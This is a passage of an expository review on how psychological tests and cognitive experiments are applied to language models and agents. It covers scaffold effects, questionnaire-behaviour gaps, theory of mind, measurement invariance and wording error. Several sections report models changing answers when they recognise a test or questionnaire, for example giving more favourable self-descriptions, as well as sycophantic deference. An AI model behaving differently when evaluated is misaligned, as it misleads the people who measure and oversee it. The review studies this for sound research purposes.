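| Recalling word pairs | Remembering early pairs better than middle ones | 2 of 30 |
| Recognising pictures | Telling old pictures from new ones | 0 of 25 |
| Judging moving dots | Greater accuracy when more dots move together | 5 of 24 |
| Spotting phishing emails | Telling phishing from legitimate emails | 36 of 40 |
| Foraging | Staying longer in a patch when travel is costly | 0 of 32 |
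| Combining elements | Finding new combinations more often than chance | 7 of 24 |
| Moral dilemmas | Saving the larger group | 20 of 20 |

Fernandez and colleagues divide the signatures into capacities, which are also needed for good performance, and biases, which include preferences that no standard of performance requires. Staying longer when travel is costly counts as a capacity because it earns more reward, while preferring to save humans over pets counts as a bias. In the sessions with enough data, agents showed capacities in 31% of testable cases and biases in 66%. A single average for "human-like behaviour" would have hidden this difference and made the agents look more capable than they were.

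But the two groups of signatures also came from different kinds of task. Four of the six biases came from the moral dilemmas, which are separate vignettes even when shown in a browser. Agents may have shown these biases easily because the dilemmas required no learning, memory or planning. The 66% figure is therefore weak evidence that agents reproduce human biases in tasks that unfold over time.

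The low-cost models might have been too weak, so Fernandez and colleagues also ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model though no longer OpenAI's best, once on each experiment. Its average completion score was 0.96, compared with 0.75 for the other four models, and its average signature score was 0.66, compared with 0.49. On picture recognition, its signature score was perfect, while the others averaged 0.24. Yet it beat the best of the cheaper models on only four of the ten experiments. One session per experiment is too little to show whether the cheaper models were too weak, because signature scores varied between sessions. In 28 of the main study's 40 combinations of model and experiment, the score was zero in some sessions and above zero in others.

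No human participants have taken these versions of the tests. Most of the accuracy baselines come from data released by the original studies, whose participants used different materials. For instance, the picture test shows generated shapes instead of photographs, and the shapes are probably easier to tell apart. If no agent shows the foraging pattern, the page might be the reason, and the simplest way to check is to have people use it.

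### Similar results, different behaviour

*Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (Rmus, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) compares humans and AI agents on the same 30 short browser tasks. It uses data from 97 of the 100 people recruited, and 50 runs each from agents using GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer, stronger models than all three are now available.

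On 13 tasks, the agents' performance did not differ significantly from people's. Rmus and colleagues then trained a classifier to tell people from agents by *process features*, which describe how a participant arrived at a result, such as how often they repeat a choice after a win or whether they remember the start of a list better than its middle. On these 13 tasks, the classifier's average AUC was 0.88, compared with 0.55 using performance alone. AUC is the chance that the classifier rates a random human session as more human than a random agent session, so guessing would score 0.5. When picking out pictures from a grid, for example, people and agents did equally well but clicked in different orders.

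A multiple-choice test that records only the final answer would miss these differences, so equal scores are weak evidence that a person and an agent solved a task in the same way. The differences may not all be psychological, however. Some features, such as the precision and order of clicks, depend on the software that turned the model's reply into a mouse action. The classifier also had more information about process than about performance, because each task had several process features but only one performance measure.

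Rmus and colleagues also tried to remove the differences by training older Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.3 models on three tasks. When they trained the models directly on the process features, a classifier labeled an average of 66% of the models' sessions as human. That share fell to 39% when the classifier used features left out of training, and to 20% when the models did a different task. A model can therefore acquire a human-looking signature without becoming more human-like in general, which is a reason to test several signatures on several tasks.

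### The model and its scaffold

The agents in these studies would have behaved differently with other software around them. GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy on the N-back task rose from chance to 77.5% without any change to the model, because the scaffold let it see earlier letters. The first result still describes a model without a record of earlier events, but anyone predicting an agent's behavior needs the result for the agent they intend to use.

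The rules for using tools can matter as much as memory. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* adapts the marshmallow test so that agents choose to eat or wait in each simulated minute and have a tool for asking themselves questions. Across 19,200 runs, 75.9% of the agents waited until the end and 24.1% ate. About half of those that ate did so at the very beginning. A single question at the start would probably have recorded those that ate later as choosing to wait.

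Requiring the agents to use the self-questioning tool, rather than allowing it, raised the odds of eating the treat in a given minute by 42%, although a developer might have expected it to help them wait. Personas had far larger effects. The odds were 66 times higher for an agent with a child persona than for one with an adult persona. The interactive version restores the repeated decision to wait, but the treat still exists only in the text, so the difference between personas could reflect what the models had read about children and marshmallows.

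A study that uses the same scaffold for every model can compare only combinations of model and scaffold. In CogArena, all the models used Browser-Use, a program that turns a model's replies into clicks and keypresses. Fernandez and colleagues had to exclude two further models because Browser-Use rejected the format of their replies, which is not evidence about those models' memory or judgement. To find out whether a difference comes from the model, researchers need to test each model with several scaffolds, as MindGym does with its memory designs. If one model scores highest with all of them, its lead is less likely to come from a particular scaffold.

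### When the interface gets in the way

A defender of multiple choice could reply that a memory test shouldn't depend on whether an agent can find a button. The completion figures in CogArena support this objection. A program that pressed random keys finished every experiment, while none of the four models did, yet the program clearly didn't have better judgement. Psychologists use the term *construct-irrelevant variance* for differences in scores that come from something other than the construct.

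Visual input causes a similar problem. The moving-dot task depends on how many dots drift in the same direction. An agent that receives one screenshot per step can't see that motion, so its failure doesn't show how it would weigh the information if it had it. When Fernandez and colleagues removed the screenshots, scores on the phishing task dropped by 49%, even though the emails were still available as text. The agents seem to have used screenshots to navigate the page as well as to see the stimuli.

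Fernandez and colleagues score completion separately and leave out signatures that a session cannot test. This is better than counting every unfinished session as a psychological failure, but it can make the remaining sessions unrepresentative. Qwen3-VL 235B's average overall score was 26.4 out of 100 across all its sessions and 48.3 across the 41 with enough data. None of those 41 came from the moral dilemmas, the marble choices or picture recognition, so the second average covers only seven experiments.

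An interactive test can also fail to produce the situation it needs. In CogArena's repeated prisoner's dilemma, the opponent copies the agent's previous move. An agent that always cooperates therefore never faces a defection, and the test can't measure whether it would retaliate. Only one of the 40 sessions could test for retaliation. A fixed protocol could tell every model that its opponent had defected.

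These problems are a reason to test acting over time separately from operating a browser. MindGym already does this by having agents reply with a numbered action, which the program carries out. Researchers could give the same model the same task as a vignette, a replay, an interactive text version and a browser version. If an effect appeared in the first three but not in the browser, the interface would be the likely cause. If it disappeared in the interactive text version, where the model must act on its own earlier choices, better vision or clicking would not restore it. Researchers could also use a control task with the same buttons but trivial content to measure how often an agent fails for mechanical reasons.

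Some failures that look mechanical still matter, however. Stopping early is a nuisance in a test of picture memory, but it could be the behaviour of interest in a test of persistence, if the agent understood that the task had not ended. A company that plans to use the same model with the same browser software also needs to know that the agent often stops too soon, whatever the reason.

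## Whether the answers agree with behaviour and with other tests

Researchers compare a benchmark score with other measures to check whether it relates to anything outside the test. This check is needed even after better software and a balanced order of options have removed errors from the score. Convergent evidence comes from tests of the same construct, and discriminant evidence comes from tests of other constructs. Researchers also look for *predictive evidence*, a relation between the score and what the model does outside the test.

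Suppose a researcher gives 40 models a line test of conformity and takes three other measures. The table shows two invented sets of correlations between those measures and the line-test score.

| Other measure | Kind of evidence | Support | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity in a word-choice test | Convergent | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Score on a knowledge test | Discriminant | −0.10 | −0.70 |
| Correct verdicts the model abandons when other agents outvote it at work | Predictive | 0.45 | 0.05 |

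In the "support" column, models that conform in the line test also tend to conform in the word test and at work, whatever their general knowledge. In the "failure" column, the two conformity tests still agree fairly well, but this may be due to differences in knowledge. If the word test, like the line test, correlates at −0.70 with knowledge, those differences alone would produce a correlation of (−0.70) × (−0.70) = 0.49 between the two tests. Both tests would then mainly identify weak models, and the line test would barely help predict which models conform at work.

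### Sexism, racism and morality in 17 models

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, made such comparisons with three questionnaires written for people. One measures hostile and benevolent sexism, another racism towards Black Americans, and the third five moral concerns, including care, fairness and respect for authority. Seventeen models answered each item by choosing a number on a fixed scale. They were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Centaur, which was trained on data from psychological experiments, and models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3, Mistral, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 families. All are older than the strongest models of late 2026.

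The models' reliability depended on what the researchers changed in the test. When they reworded the items, most models were about as consistent as 150 Americans who answered both versions. When they replaced a colon with a question mark at the end of the prompt, most models kept at least three quarters of their answers. Reversing the answer scale changed many more answers. Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism questionnaire, and Llama 3.1 8B kept 28% on the racism one.

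The correlations between tests were in the directions that human research predicts. Models with higher sexism scores had higher racism scores (0.47), those that valued authority more scored higher on benevolent sexism (0.43), and those that valued fairness more scored lower on hostile sexism (−0.37). This convergent evidence is weak because there were 17 models, many of them different sizes of the same product. With a sample that small, a correlation of 0.47 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to almost 0.8.

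Jung and colleagues then tested the models' behaviour in realistic tasks. The models wrote reference letters for men and women, and the researchers counted gender-stereotyped words. The models also recommended neighbourhoods to users who differed only in race, and gave advice on moral dilemmas. Centaur could not follow the instructions, which left 16 models. For all three constructs, the questionnaire scores had weak positive or negative correlations with behaviour. The correlations were negative for sexism and racism, so models with lower scores tended to show more bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score but often used words such as "warm" and "generous" in its letters for women.

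One possible reason is that a blunt statement such as "Women are too easily offended" triggers a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter does not. But the tasks also need to be validated. Calling a woman warm is not the same as believing that women seek power over men, and a model might recommend different neighbourhoods to people of different races because it has learned where they tend to live. There was also only one task per construct. The results are a good reason not to use these questionnaires to choose a model for writing fair references, but they don't show whether the questionnaires or the tasks measure sexism better.

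### Items whose purpose is obvious

Safety training can shape the answers only if models can recognise what a questionnaire is about. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested this ability in eight freely downloadable models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and GPT-OSS series, all weaker than the strongest models of late 2026. The models first rated themselves on fixed-scale questionnaires about ten values and the *Big Five* personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism).

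Song and colleagues measured behaviour using 104 real requests for advice or conversation, each with five prepared replies. They calculated the probability that each model would produce each reply. Earlier research had linked the replies to values and traits by asking 681 people how closely each reply matched their own thinking. A model's score for a value was the average log probability of the replies linked to that value.

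Each method ranks the ten values from strongest to weakest in a model. Two values questionnaires gave similar rankings, with an average correlation of 0.74. The rankings from reply probabilities correlated with those from the questionnaires at only 0.31 and 0.28. For the five personality traits, two personality questionnaires correlated with each other at 0.77. Their correlations with the reply probabilities were 0.26 and 0.11.

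The models' answers to questionnaire items about the same trait were also much more alike than the probabilities they gave to replies linked to the same trait. In the longer personality questionnaire, the trait an item measured explained 49% of the variation in item scores, compared with about 9% expected by chance. For the replies, the trait explained no more of the variation in probabilities than expected by chance.

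Models could easily identify what the questionnaire items measured. Song and colleagues asked seven of the models whether each item measured a given value or trait, and scored their answers from 0 to 1, penalising both misses and false alarms. The averages were 0.69 to 0.83 for the questionnaires and 0.09 for the realistic replies. The researchers then rewrote 84 items to make their purpose less obvious, for instance changing "Is talkative" to a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after others have run out of things to say. The share of variation explained by the trait fell from 49% to 24%, and agreement with the reply probabilities rose. Rewording weakened the pattern in the values questionnaire in only five of the eight models. Obvious wording therefore seems to account for much of the apparent consistency of these models' personalities, and perhaps some of the consistency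 of their values.

The replies have some value as a standard of comparison, because in people, questionnaire profiles predicted which replies a person would find close to their own thinking. However, judging a finished text is closer to filling in a questionnaire than to writing a reply, and nobody has shown that questionnaires predict what people would write in response to these requests. The probability of a reply also depends on its length and style, though Song and colleagues still found the gap after adjusting for length.

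### Asking about one specific action

Questions about broad traits and attitudes may be the wrong questions. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared a Big Five questionnaire with questions about particular actions. The questionnaire uses general descriptions of a person, such as "I see myself as someone who is cautious", while a specific item such as "I intend to flip cards carefully" refers to a card game the model will play. The specific questions follow the *theory of planned behaviour*, in which an intention leads to an action and depends on the person's attitude to the action, other people's expectations and the person's sense of control.

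The 11 models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen2.5 72B, Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V3.1, Phi-4 and Mistral Large, all older or cheaper than the strongest of late 2026. They answered the questions on rating scales and completed four tasks:

- **Risk:** deciding how many cards to turn over when some carry penalties.
- **Sycophancy:** answering a moral dilemma, then answering again after someone disagrees.
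- **Honesty:** stating their confidence in answers to factual questions, then reviewing it.
- **Implicit bias:** a text version of the implicit association test.

Each model did 54 runs per task, covering 27 combinations of settings, each with two opposite sets of questions. In the sycophancy task, one set was about independent judgement and the other about deferring when uncertain. The correlations below are between a model's answers and its behaviour across these runs, averaged over the models. The honesty correlations use the model's attitude to the action, and those for the other tasks use its intention.

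| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Separate conversations, with personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.09 |
| Risk | 0.22 | 0.12 | No clear change |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | −0.63 |

Within one conversation, the average correlation for the first three tasks was 0.40. One meta-analysis found that people's intentions correlate with their actions at about 0.47. Big Five scores correlated with behaviour at no more than 0.07 on the same tasks, whereas broad traits in people can reach about 0.20. The choice of questions therefore matters a great deal, and a personality questionnaire's failure to predict behaviour doesn't show that a model's statements about itself are always uninformative.

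On the implicit bias test, however, runs with a stronger stated intention to avoid bias had more stereotyped associations. Kocielnik and colleagues had expected this, since people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it. But stated and implicit attitudes usually have a weak positive correlation in humans, so the correlation of −0.59 is not typical of humans.

The correlation is also hard to compare directly with those from human studies, which relate the intentions and actions of different people. Here it is between runs of a single model, half of which began with questions about the opposite policy. If questions about deferring make a model defer, its answers and behaviour will correlate even if it has no lasting tendency to defer. This seems to have happened with sycophancy, where the correlation disappeared in the separate conversations. The models' answers stayed fairly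 similar between the two kinds of session (0.59), but their behaviour did not (−0.02).

Most of the correlation for honesty remained when the questions and the behaviour were in separate conversations, so priming within the conversation can't explain all of it. But only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B still had a clearly positive average correlation across all four tasks. Kocielnik and colleagues recommend separating the questions from the behaviour in any safety test, because a deployed model will rarely have just filled in a questionnaire about what it is going to do.

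They also gave the models 30 character descriptions to test whether a stable identity would restore the link. The personas made self-reports more consistent between conversations in 75% of the combinations of model and task, but did not restore the link in any model that had lost it. Song and colleagues found something similar with demographic personas, such as an older or a right-wing person. On the main values questionnaire, these personas mostly changed models' answers in the same direction as real differences between groups of Europeans, but changed the reply probabilities in directions unrelated to those differences. A developer who checks a persona with a questionnaire could easily overestimate how much it has changed the model's behaviour.

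### False beliefs in children and models

Theory of mind allows a closer comparison between answers and actions, because researchers can build both from the same story. In the classic test for children, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. The experimenter asks the child where Sally will look. A child who answers "in the basket" has kept Sally's false belief separate from what the child knows. A second question, about where the marble really is, checks that the child followed the story. The multiple-choice form is simple:

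```
Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room.
While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box.
Sally comes back.
```

Where will Sally look for the marble?
A  In the basket
B  In the box
```

A model could get this right by guessing, by remembering the famous story, or by always choosing the first place mentioned. *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) checked for such shortcuts in GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now long out of date. GPT-3.5 had passed a version in which Sam finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", giving a 99% probability to the continuation that she believes the bag is full of chocolate. Ullman then made small changes that should have removed Sam's false belief.

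| Change to the story | Probability of "chocolate" |
|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend she believes has told her it holds popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |

When the text about the transparent bag went on to say that Sam was delighted and "loves eating", GPT-3.5 favoured popcorn, but an accidental extra space earlier in the story made it favour chocolate. Ullman argues that such failures should count for more than a high average. A machine that gets 5 × 5 right but fails completely on 213 × 261 has probably memorised answers instead of learning to multiply.

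A model can fail a theory-of-mind test for reasons other than a lack of theory of mind. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) changed the transparent-container story a little at a time to find out why older models got it wrong. The models often lacked a piece of common sense about seeing: they had not inferred that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. Stating that inference in the story would show whether a model could do the rest of the reasoning.

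Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, do well despite most of these changes. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok-3-mini, and Claude with and without reasoning. All of these models are older than the strongest models of late 2026. They wrote new stories in case the models had been trained on Ullman's, and collected mostly open-ended answers with explanations. All the models passed the classic task. On the new stories about labels and trusted advice, the reasoning models usually got full marks, and Claude did better with reasoning.

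The models still did poorly when the containers were transparent or when the object was on top of a container instead of inside it. GPT-5 got half marks on the transparent-container stories, and all other scores on the two changes were zero. De Haan and colleagues suggest that these stories require a mental picture of the room.

The wording could also explain the zeros. In the new story about objects on top of containers, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, Lin moves it onto a suitcase, and Adu comes back into the room not knowing what has happened. Ullman's version says that the returning character looks around, but the new one does not. A reader could reasonably say that Adu still thinks the flower is on the chest as he walks in. Unless people nearly always give the other answer, the zeros are poor evidence that these models lack theory of mind.

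*CoMMET* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows why it is useful to compare models' scores with people's. It used stories told over several turns with open-ended questions, and counted a story as correct only if every answer was right. In the text-only version, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, none of them among the strongest models of late 2026, got 93% to 98% of the belief stories right, compared with 84% for people. On stories that combined beliefs with desires, the models got 38% to 57% right, which was still better than the 25% people got.

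### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

A correct prediction is not much use if the model doesn't act on it. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call the ability to predict what others will do *literal theory of mind*, and the ability to adapt to them *functional theory of mind*. We usually assume that people who have the first ability will use it to adapt to others.

They had models play 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against a partner that always made the same move. A win was worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The measure of adaptation is the average *regret* per round,

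regret = (1/T) Σ (r*ₜ − rₜ),

where T is the number of rounds, rₜ is the player's payoff in round t, and r*ₜ is the payoff from the best possible play. Perfect play has a regret of 0, and random play averages 1. Riemer and colleagues also asked the models to predict the partner's moves, and calculated what their regret would have been if they had acted on those predictions.

| Player | Correct predictions | Regret if it had used its predictions | Actual regret |
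|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled 32B | 63.7% | 0.54 | 0.07 |

In rock-paper-scissors, Llama 2 70B almost always predicted its opponent's next move correctly but played little better than chance. Choosing evenly among the three moves is the safest strategy against an unknown opponent, but it makes no sense against one that has played rock 50 times in a row. Mixtral had the same problem in two other games. It predicted about 97% of its partner's moves in a coordination game and 98% in the prisoner's dilemma, but its regret was more than nine times what it would have been if it had played the best response to its predictions. Llama 3 70B did worse than the simple program even when its partner's next move was in the prompt.

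The DeepSeek model, which learned to reason before acting, reversed the pattern: it played well but predicted badly. Its play was less dependable when the partner responded to its moves. In the prisoner's dilemma, its regret against such a partner was 4.79, compared with 0.25 for the program. All these models are old, and their exact scores matter less now than the finding that a model can be good at either prediction or adaptation without being good at the other. A multiple-choice question about what a partner will do next measures only prediction.

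Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, compared answers and actions in newer models. In the question form of their tasks, the model read a story and said what each character believed. In the action form, it had to give characters those beliefs by moving characters and objects between rooms. To give Sally a false belief about the marble, for example, the model had to send her out of the room before moving the marble. The models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1, all older than the strongest models of late 2026.

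For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the odds of passing a false-belief task were about eight times lower in the action form than in the question-and-answer form. GPT-5 did about equally well in both forms and was the only model to outperform the human participants on the action tasks. A question-and-answer test would therefore have overstated how well Claude Sonnet 4.5 could act on its knowledge of other people's beliefs, but not how well GPT-5 could.

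### What a failed correlation shows

When a score doesn't predict behaviour, the test may be bad, the behaviour may be a bad measure of the construct, or the model may not have the construct at all. A low correlation is also normal in people when the behaviour is a single action, because one action depends on many things besides a trait. Measurement error lowers it further:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the behaviour).

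Suppose a trait truly correlates at 0.6 with some kind of behaviour. If the test has a reliability of 0.8 and a single action has a reliability of 0.3, the observed correlation would be only 0.29. Averaging ten actions would raise the reliability of the behaviour measure to about 0.81 and the observed correlation to 0.48. Researchers should therefore record many actions before concluding that a model's answers and behaviour are unrelated.

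When a model's answers do not match its behaviour, a bad test is the most likely explanation if different questions predict the same behaviour better, as the specific questions did in Kocielnik and colleagues' study. A bad test is also likely if reversing the answer scale changes most of the answers. Researchers can find out whether the behavioural measure is at fault by checking whether the test predicts that behaviour in people, and whether several tasks for the same construct agree with one another. Jung and colleagues' reference letters would be a more convincing measure of sexism if models that wrote biased letters also gave biased career advice.

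The third explanation requires the most evidence. If several reliable measures of a construct agree in people but not in models, the models may have separate abilities or habits where people have one. Riemer and colleagues' results suggest this is true of theory of mind in the models they tested. Most of those models predicted their partners very well, which is part of what "theory of mind" covers, but the term would also lead a reader to expect that they could use those predictions.

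Agreement between tests also doesn't show that they measure the intended construct. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, distinguish between matching people's answers and matching the computation that produces them. They use the example of the mirror test, in which an animal or child shows that it recognises its reflection by touching a red dot on its own forehead. They imagine an engineer who programs a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would always pass this test and any other that used a red dot on the forehead. If the dot were on its shoulder, the robot would still raise its arm to its forehead, showing that it doesn't recognise its reflection.

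## What a difference between two models' scores means

People usually use benchmarks to compare models. Suppose one model follows a wrong majority on 40% of the line items and another on 30%. These scores are comparable only if the items work in the same way in both models, which giving both models the same items does not guarantee. The difference must also be larger than the error in the scores to suggest that the first model conforms more.

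### Measurement invariance

*Measurement invariance* is the condition that a test relates to its construct in the same way in every group or model compared. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) gives a formal definition, which amounts to

P(X | C, g) = P(X | C),

where X is the score, C is the test-taker's level of the construct and g is the group. If we know how strongly a test-taker has the construct, learning its group should not change the scores we expect from it.

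Suppose two models each give way to a wrong majority on 40% of the items they take at face value. Model 1 takes every item at face value and scores 40%. Model 2 treats a quarter of the items as safety tests, perhaps because seven identical wrong answers look like an attempt to mislead it, and never gives way on those. It scores 0.75 × 40% = 30%. Both models are equally likely to give way on items they take at face value, so the ten-point gap comes entirely from Model 2 treating some items as safety tests.

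Psychologists distinguish several levels of invariance, using the equation

score = τ + λC + e.

Here τ is the score expected when C is zero, λ is how much the score rises with the construct, and e is error.

| Level | What must be equal in both models | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | λ | Changes in the construct, such as those between conditions |
| Scalar | λ and τ | Average scores |
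| Strict | λ, τ and the spread of e | Average scores and how widely scores vary |

In the example, λ is 1 for Model 1 and 0.75 for Model 2, so even metric invariance fails. A preference for option A that added ten points to one model's score at every level of conformity would change τ instead. Subtracting the model's score when it answers alone would remove those ten points if the preference was equally strong in both conditions, but it would not correct a difference in λ.

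Models seem to change their answers when they detect a test. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Salecha and colleagues in which models' self-descriptions became up to 1.2 standard deviations more favourable as they answered more questionnaire items. The shift was larger in more capable models, so a capable model could look more agreeable than a weak one just because it is better at recognising a questionnaire.

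Researchers disagree about how strictly to require invariance. Didenko and colleagues point out that Christian Welzel, who created the human index behind one of GYROval's scales, rejects strict invariance as a requirement, and that his index lacks it across countries. There is reason to be stricter when comparing models than when social scientists compare countries, because response bias is a much larger problem in models. In the study of 56 models by Meyer and colleagues, it accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation in models' answers, compared with 9% to 16% in people's. A comparison of those models could therefore mostly measure how readily they agree, even though an imperfect comparison of people can still mostly measure what they think.

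### Why the usual checks are hard to run

The standard check fits the equation to each group's answers, forces λ and then τ to be equal across groups, and tests whether the fit gets worse. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) explains that this makes sense only if the equation already fits each group well. The researchers could not run it because no model of human personality acceptably fit any of their language-model data.

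Each group also needs many members. A psychologist comparing two countries can test hundreds of people in each, but a comparison of two language models has one member per group. Pooling models by developer gives a few dozen per group at best, and many of those are different sizes of the same product. Ryan Kearns's *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* describes a study that started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and kept 591 after removing redundant ones.

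Kearns doubts that language models form a population in the statistical sense. Companies may release only the models that do well on internal tests, the set of available models changes quickly, and a model's size strongly influences most of its scores. A result from today's models may therefore not hold for next year's.

With only two models, researchers can still compare scores item by item. If the scores are similar on most items but differ by 50 points on a few, those few probably measure something different in one of the models. Researchers can also rewrite the items to look like routine work, as in Bose's blind condition. If the gap between Model 1 and Model 2 then disappears, conformity was a poor explanation for it.

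### Sampling error and wording error

Many studies run the same prompt repeatedly and treat the replies as if they came from different participants. But 160 runs of one model are 160 draws from that model's *answer distribution*, the probabilities with which it gives each answer to that prompt. Repeated runs are a good way to learn about that model's answers to the prompt, but not about models in general.

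If a model gives an answer with probability p, the standard error of its observed rate over R independent runs is √(p(1 − p)/R). With p = 0.5 and R = 160, that is about 4 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of about ±8 points.

This margin covers only one wording of the prompt. Suppose the model's conformity rate varies across equally reasonable wordings with a standard deviation, σ, of 15 points. A researcher who picks one wording at random will typically miss the average rate by 15 points, even with unlimited runs. With W wordings and R runs of each,

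error² ≈ σ²/W + p(1 − p)/(W × R).

| Design | Wording error | Sampling error | Combined standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 wording, 160 runs | 15 points | 4 points | 16 points |
| 1 wording, 16,000 runs | 15 points | 0.4 points | 15 points |
| 25 wordings, 6 runs each | 3 points | 4 points | 5 points |

The last design uses 150 runs, slightly fewer than the first, and has about a third of the first's error. Increasing the number of runs of a single prompt a hundredfold barely reduces the error.

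Giving both models the same wordings can reduce the error in the difference between their rates, because a wording that raises one model's rate may also raise the other's. The wording error in the difference is σ√(2(1 − r)/W), where σ is the standard deviation of each model's rate across wordings, r is the correlation between the two models' rates across wordings, and W is the number of wordings. With one wording, the error is about 7 points if r = 0.9. If r = 0, it is 21 points, which is larger than the wording error in either model's rate alone.

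The 15 points are invented, and real wording effects may be smaller. *BiAxisBias* (2026) asked models whether they agreed with various statements, using five phrasings of the question. The yes-or-no answer changed at least once for 17.1% of the 1,600 combinations of model and statement. Answers can also change when the wording doesn't, so the researchers compared three phrasings with three identical prompts on 320 of the combinations. Answers changed in 10.5% of cases with different phrasings and 6.25% with identical ones. Wording had an effect, but randomness could account for more than half of the changes. Four of the phrasings ranked the models almost as the combined results did, reversing no more than 3.6% of pairs. For those models and that question, wording affected individual answers more than the ranking.

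Translation can have a larger effect. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) used a language model to simulate survey respondents. Switching the questionnaire between Lithuanian and English moved the average answer to an item by 0.26 points on the rating scale, about five times the difference between two runs. The items' averages in the two languages still correlated at 0.889, so a researcher who checked only the correlation could have missed the shift.

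Psychologists have known about this mistake for half a century. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) traces the idea to a 1973 paper by Clark, who called it the *language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. Researchers commit it when they test a few words or sentences and then generalise to language as a whole, ignoring how much those particular items affected the result. The usual remedy is a *mixed-effects model*, a statistical analysis that separately estimates how much answers vary between items and between participants. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) adapts it to separate the variation due to prompts, models and repeated runs. The analysis still needs enough wordings, and *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), a paper on using models to label texts, recommends at least three paraphrases. In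 the example above, three would leave a wording error of about 9 points.

Too few items cause the same problem as too few wordings. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested seven models, including a Qwen3 reasoning model, for six biases with five items each. Four of the effects went in the opposite direction from people's in all seven models, but the paper describes only one of them, framing, as a reliable reversal. It rightly does not make that claim about the other three, which include loss aversion (the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains). For those three effects, five items were too few to show that other items would give the same result, and more runs of the same five would not have helped.

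### How large comparisons are built

Researchers can get more items by generating them. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, generated 30,000 tests of 30 biases and gave them to 20 models, all now old. Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, analysed more than 2.8 million replies from 45 models on eight biases, varying the prompts systematically. The number of replies is by itself a poor guide to precision, because a scenario's peculiarities affect every reply to it.

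*CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects 258 experiments from 100 published papers, mostly about commonsense judgements such as who is to blame for an accident or what someone intends. Earlier collections, including CogBench (2024), relied on slow manual conversion and covered only text. In CogGym, an AI agent drafts a standard description of each experiment, and a researcher compares the draft with the original and sends it back for revision until the two match. This takes about an hour per experiment. The software then uses the description to generate a web page for people and a prompt for models, so the two groups receive closely matched instructions and answer options.

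Wu and colleagues tested 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. All are older than the strongest models of late 2026. Each model answered every trial ten times, using sliders in some experiments and multiple choice in others. The main score is R², the squared correlation between the model's average answers and people's. For multiple-choice questions, R² compares the share of the ten runs that chose each option with the share of people who chose it.

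| Type of experiment | Best model's R² | R² between two groups of people |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Video | 0.43 | 0.92 |

Poor conversion does not seem to explain the gap. When 521 new participants took 15 of the converted experiments, their average answers matched the original participants' much better (R² = 0.84) than Gemini 3.1 Pro's did (0.62). This is strong evidence that those 15 conversions still work on people, and few benchmarks include such a check.

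CogGym can therefore support the claim that one model's answers are closer on average to people's than another's across many commonsense experiments. Every model received one standard prompt per experiment, but averaging over 258 experiments reduces much of the error from prompt wording. The result for a single experiment is much less certain. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched people almost perfectly in some experiments and hardly at all in others, sometimes when the experiments came from the same paper.

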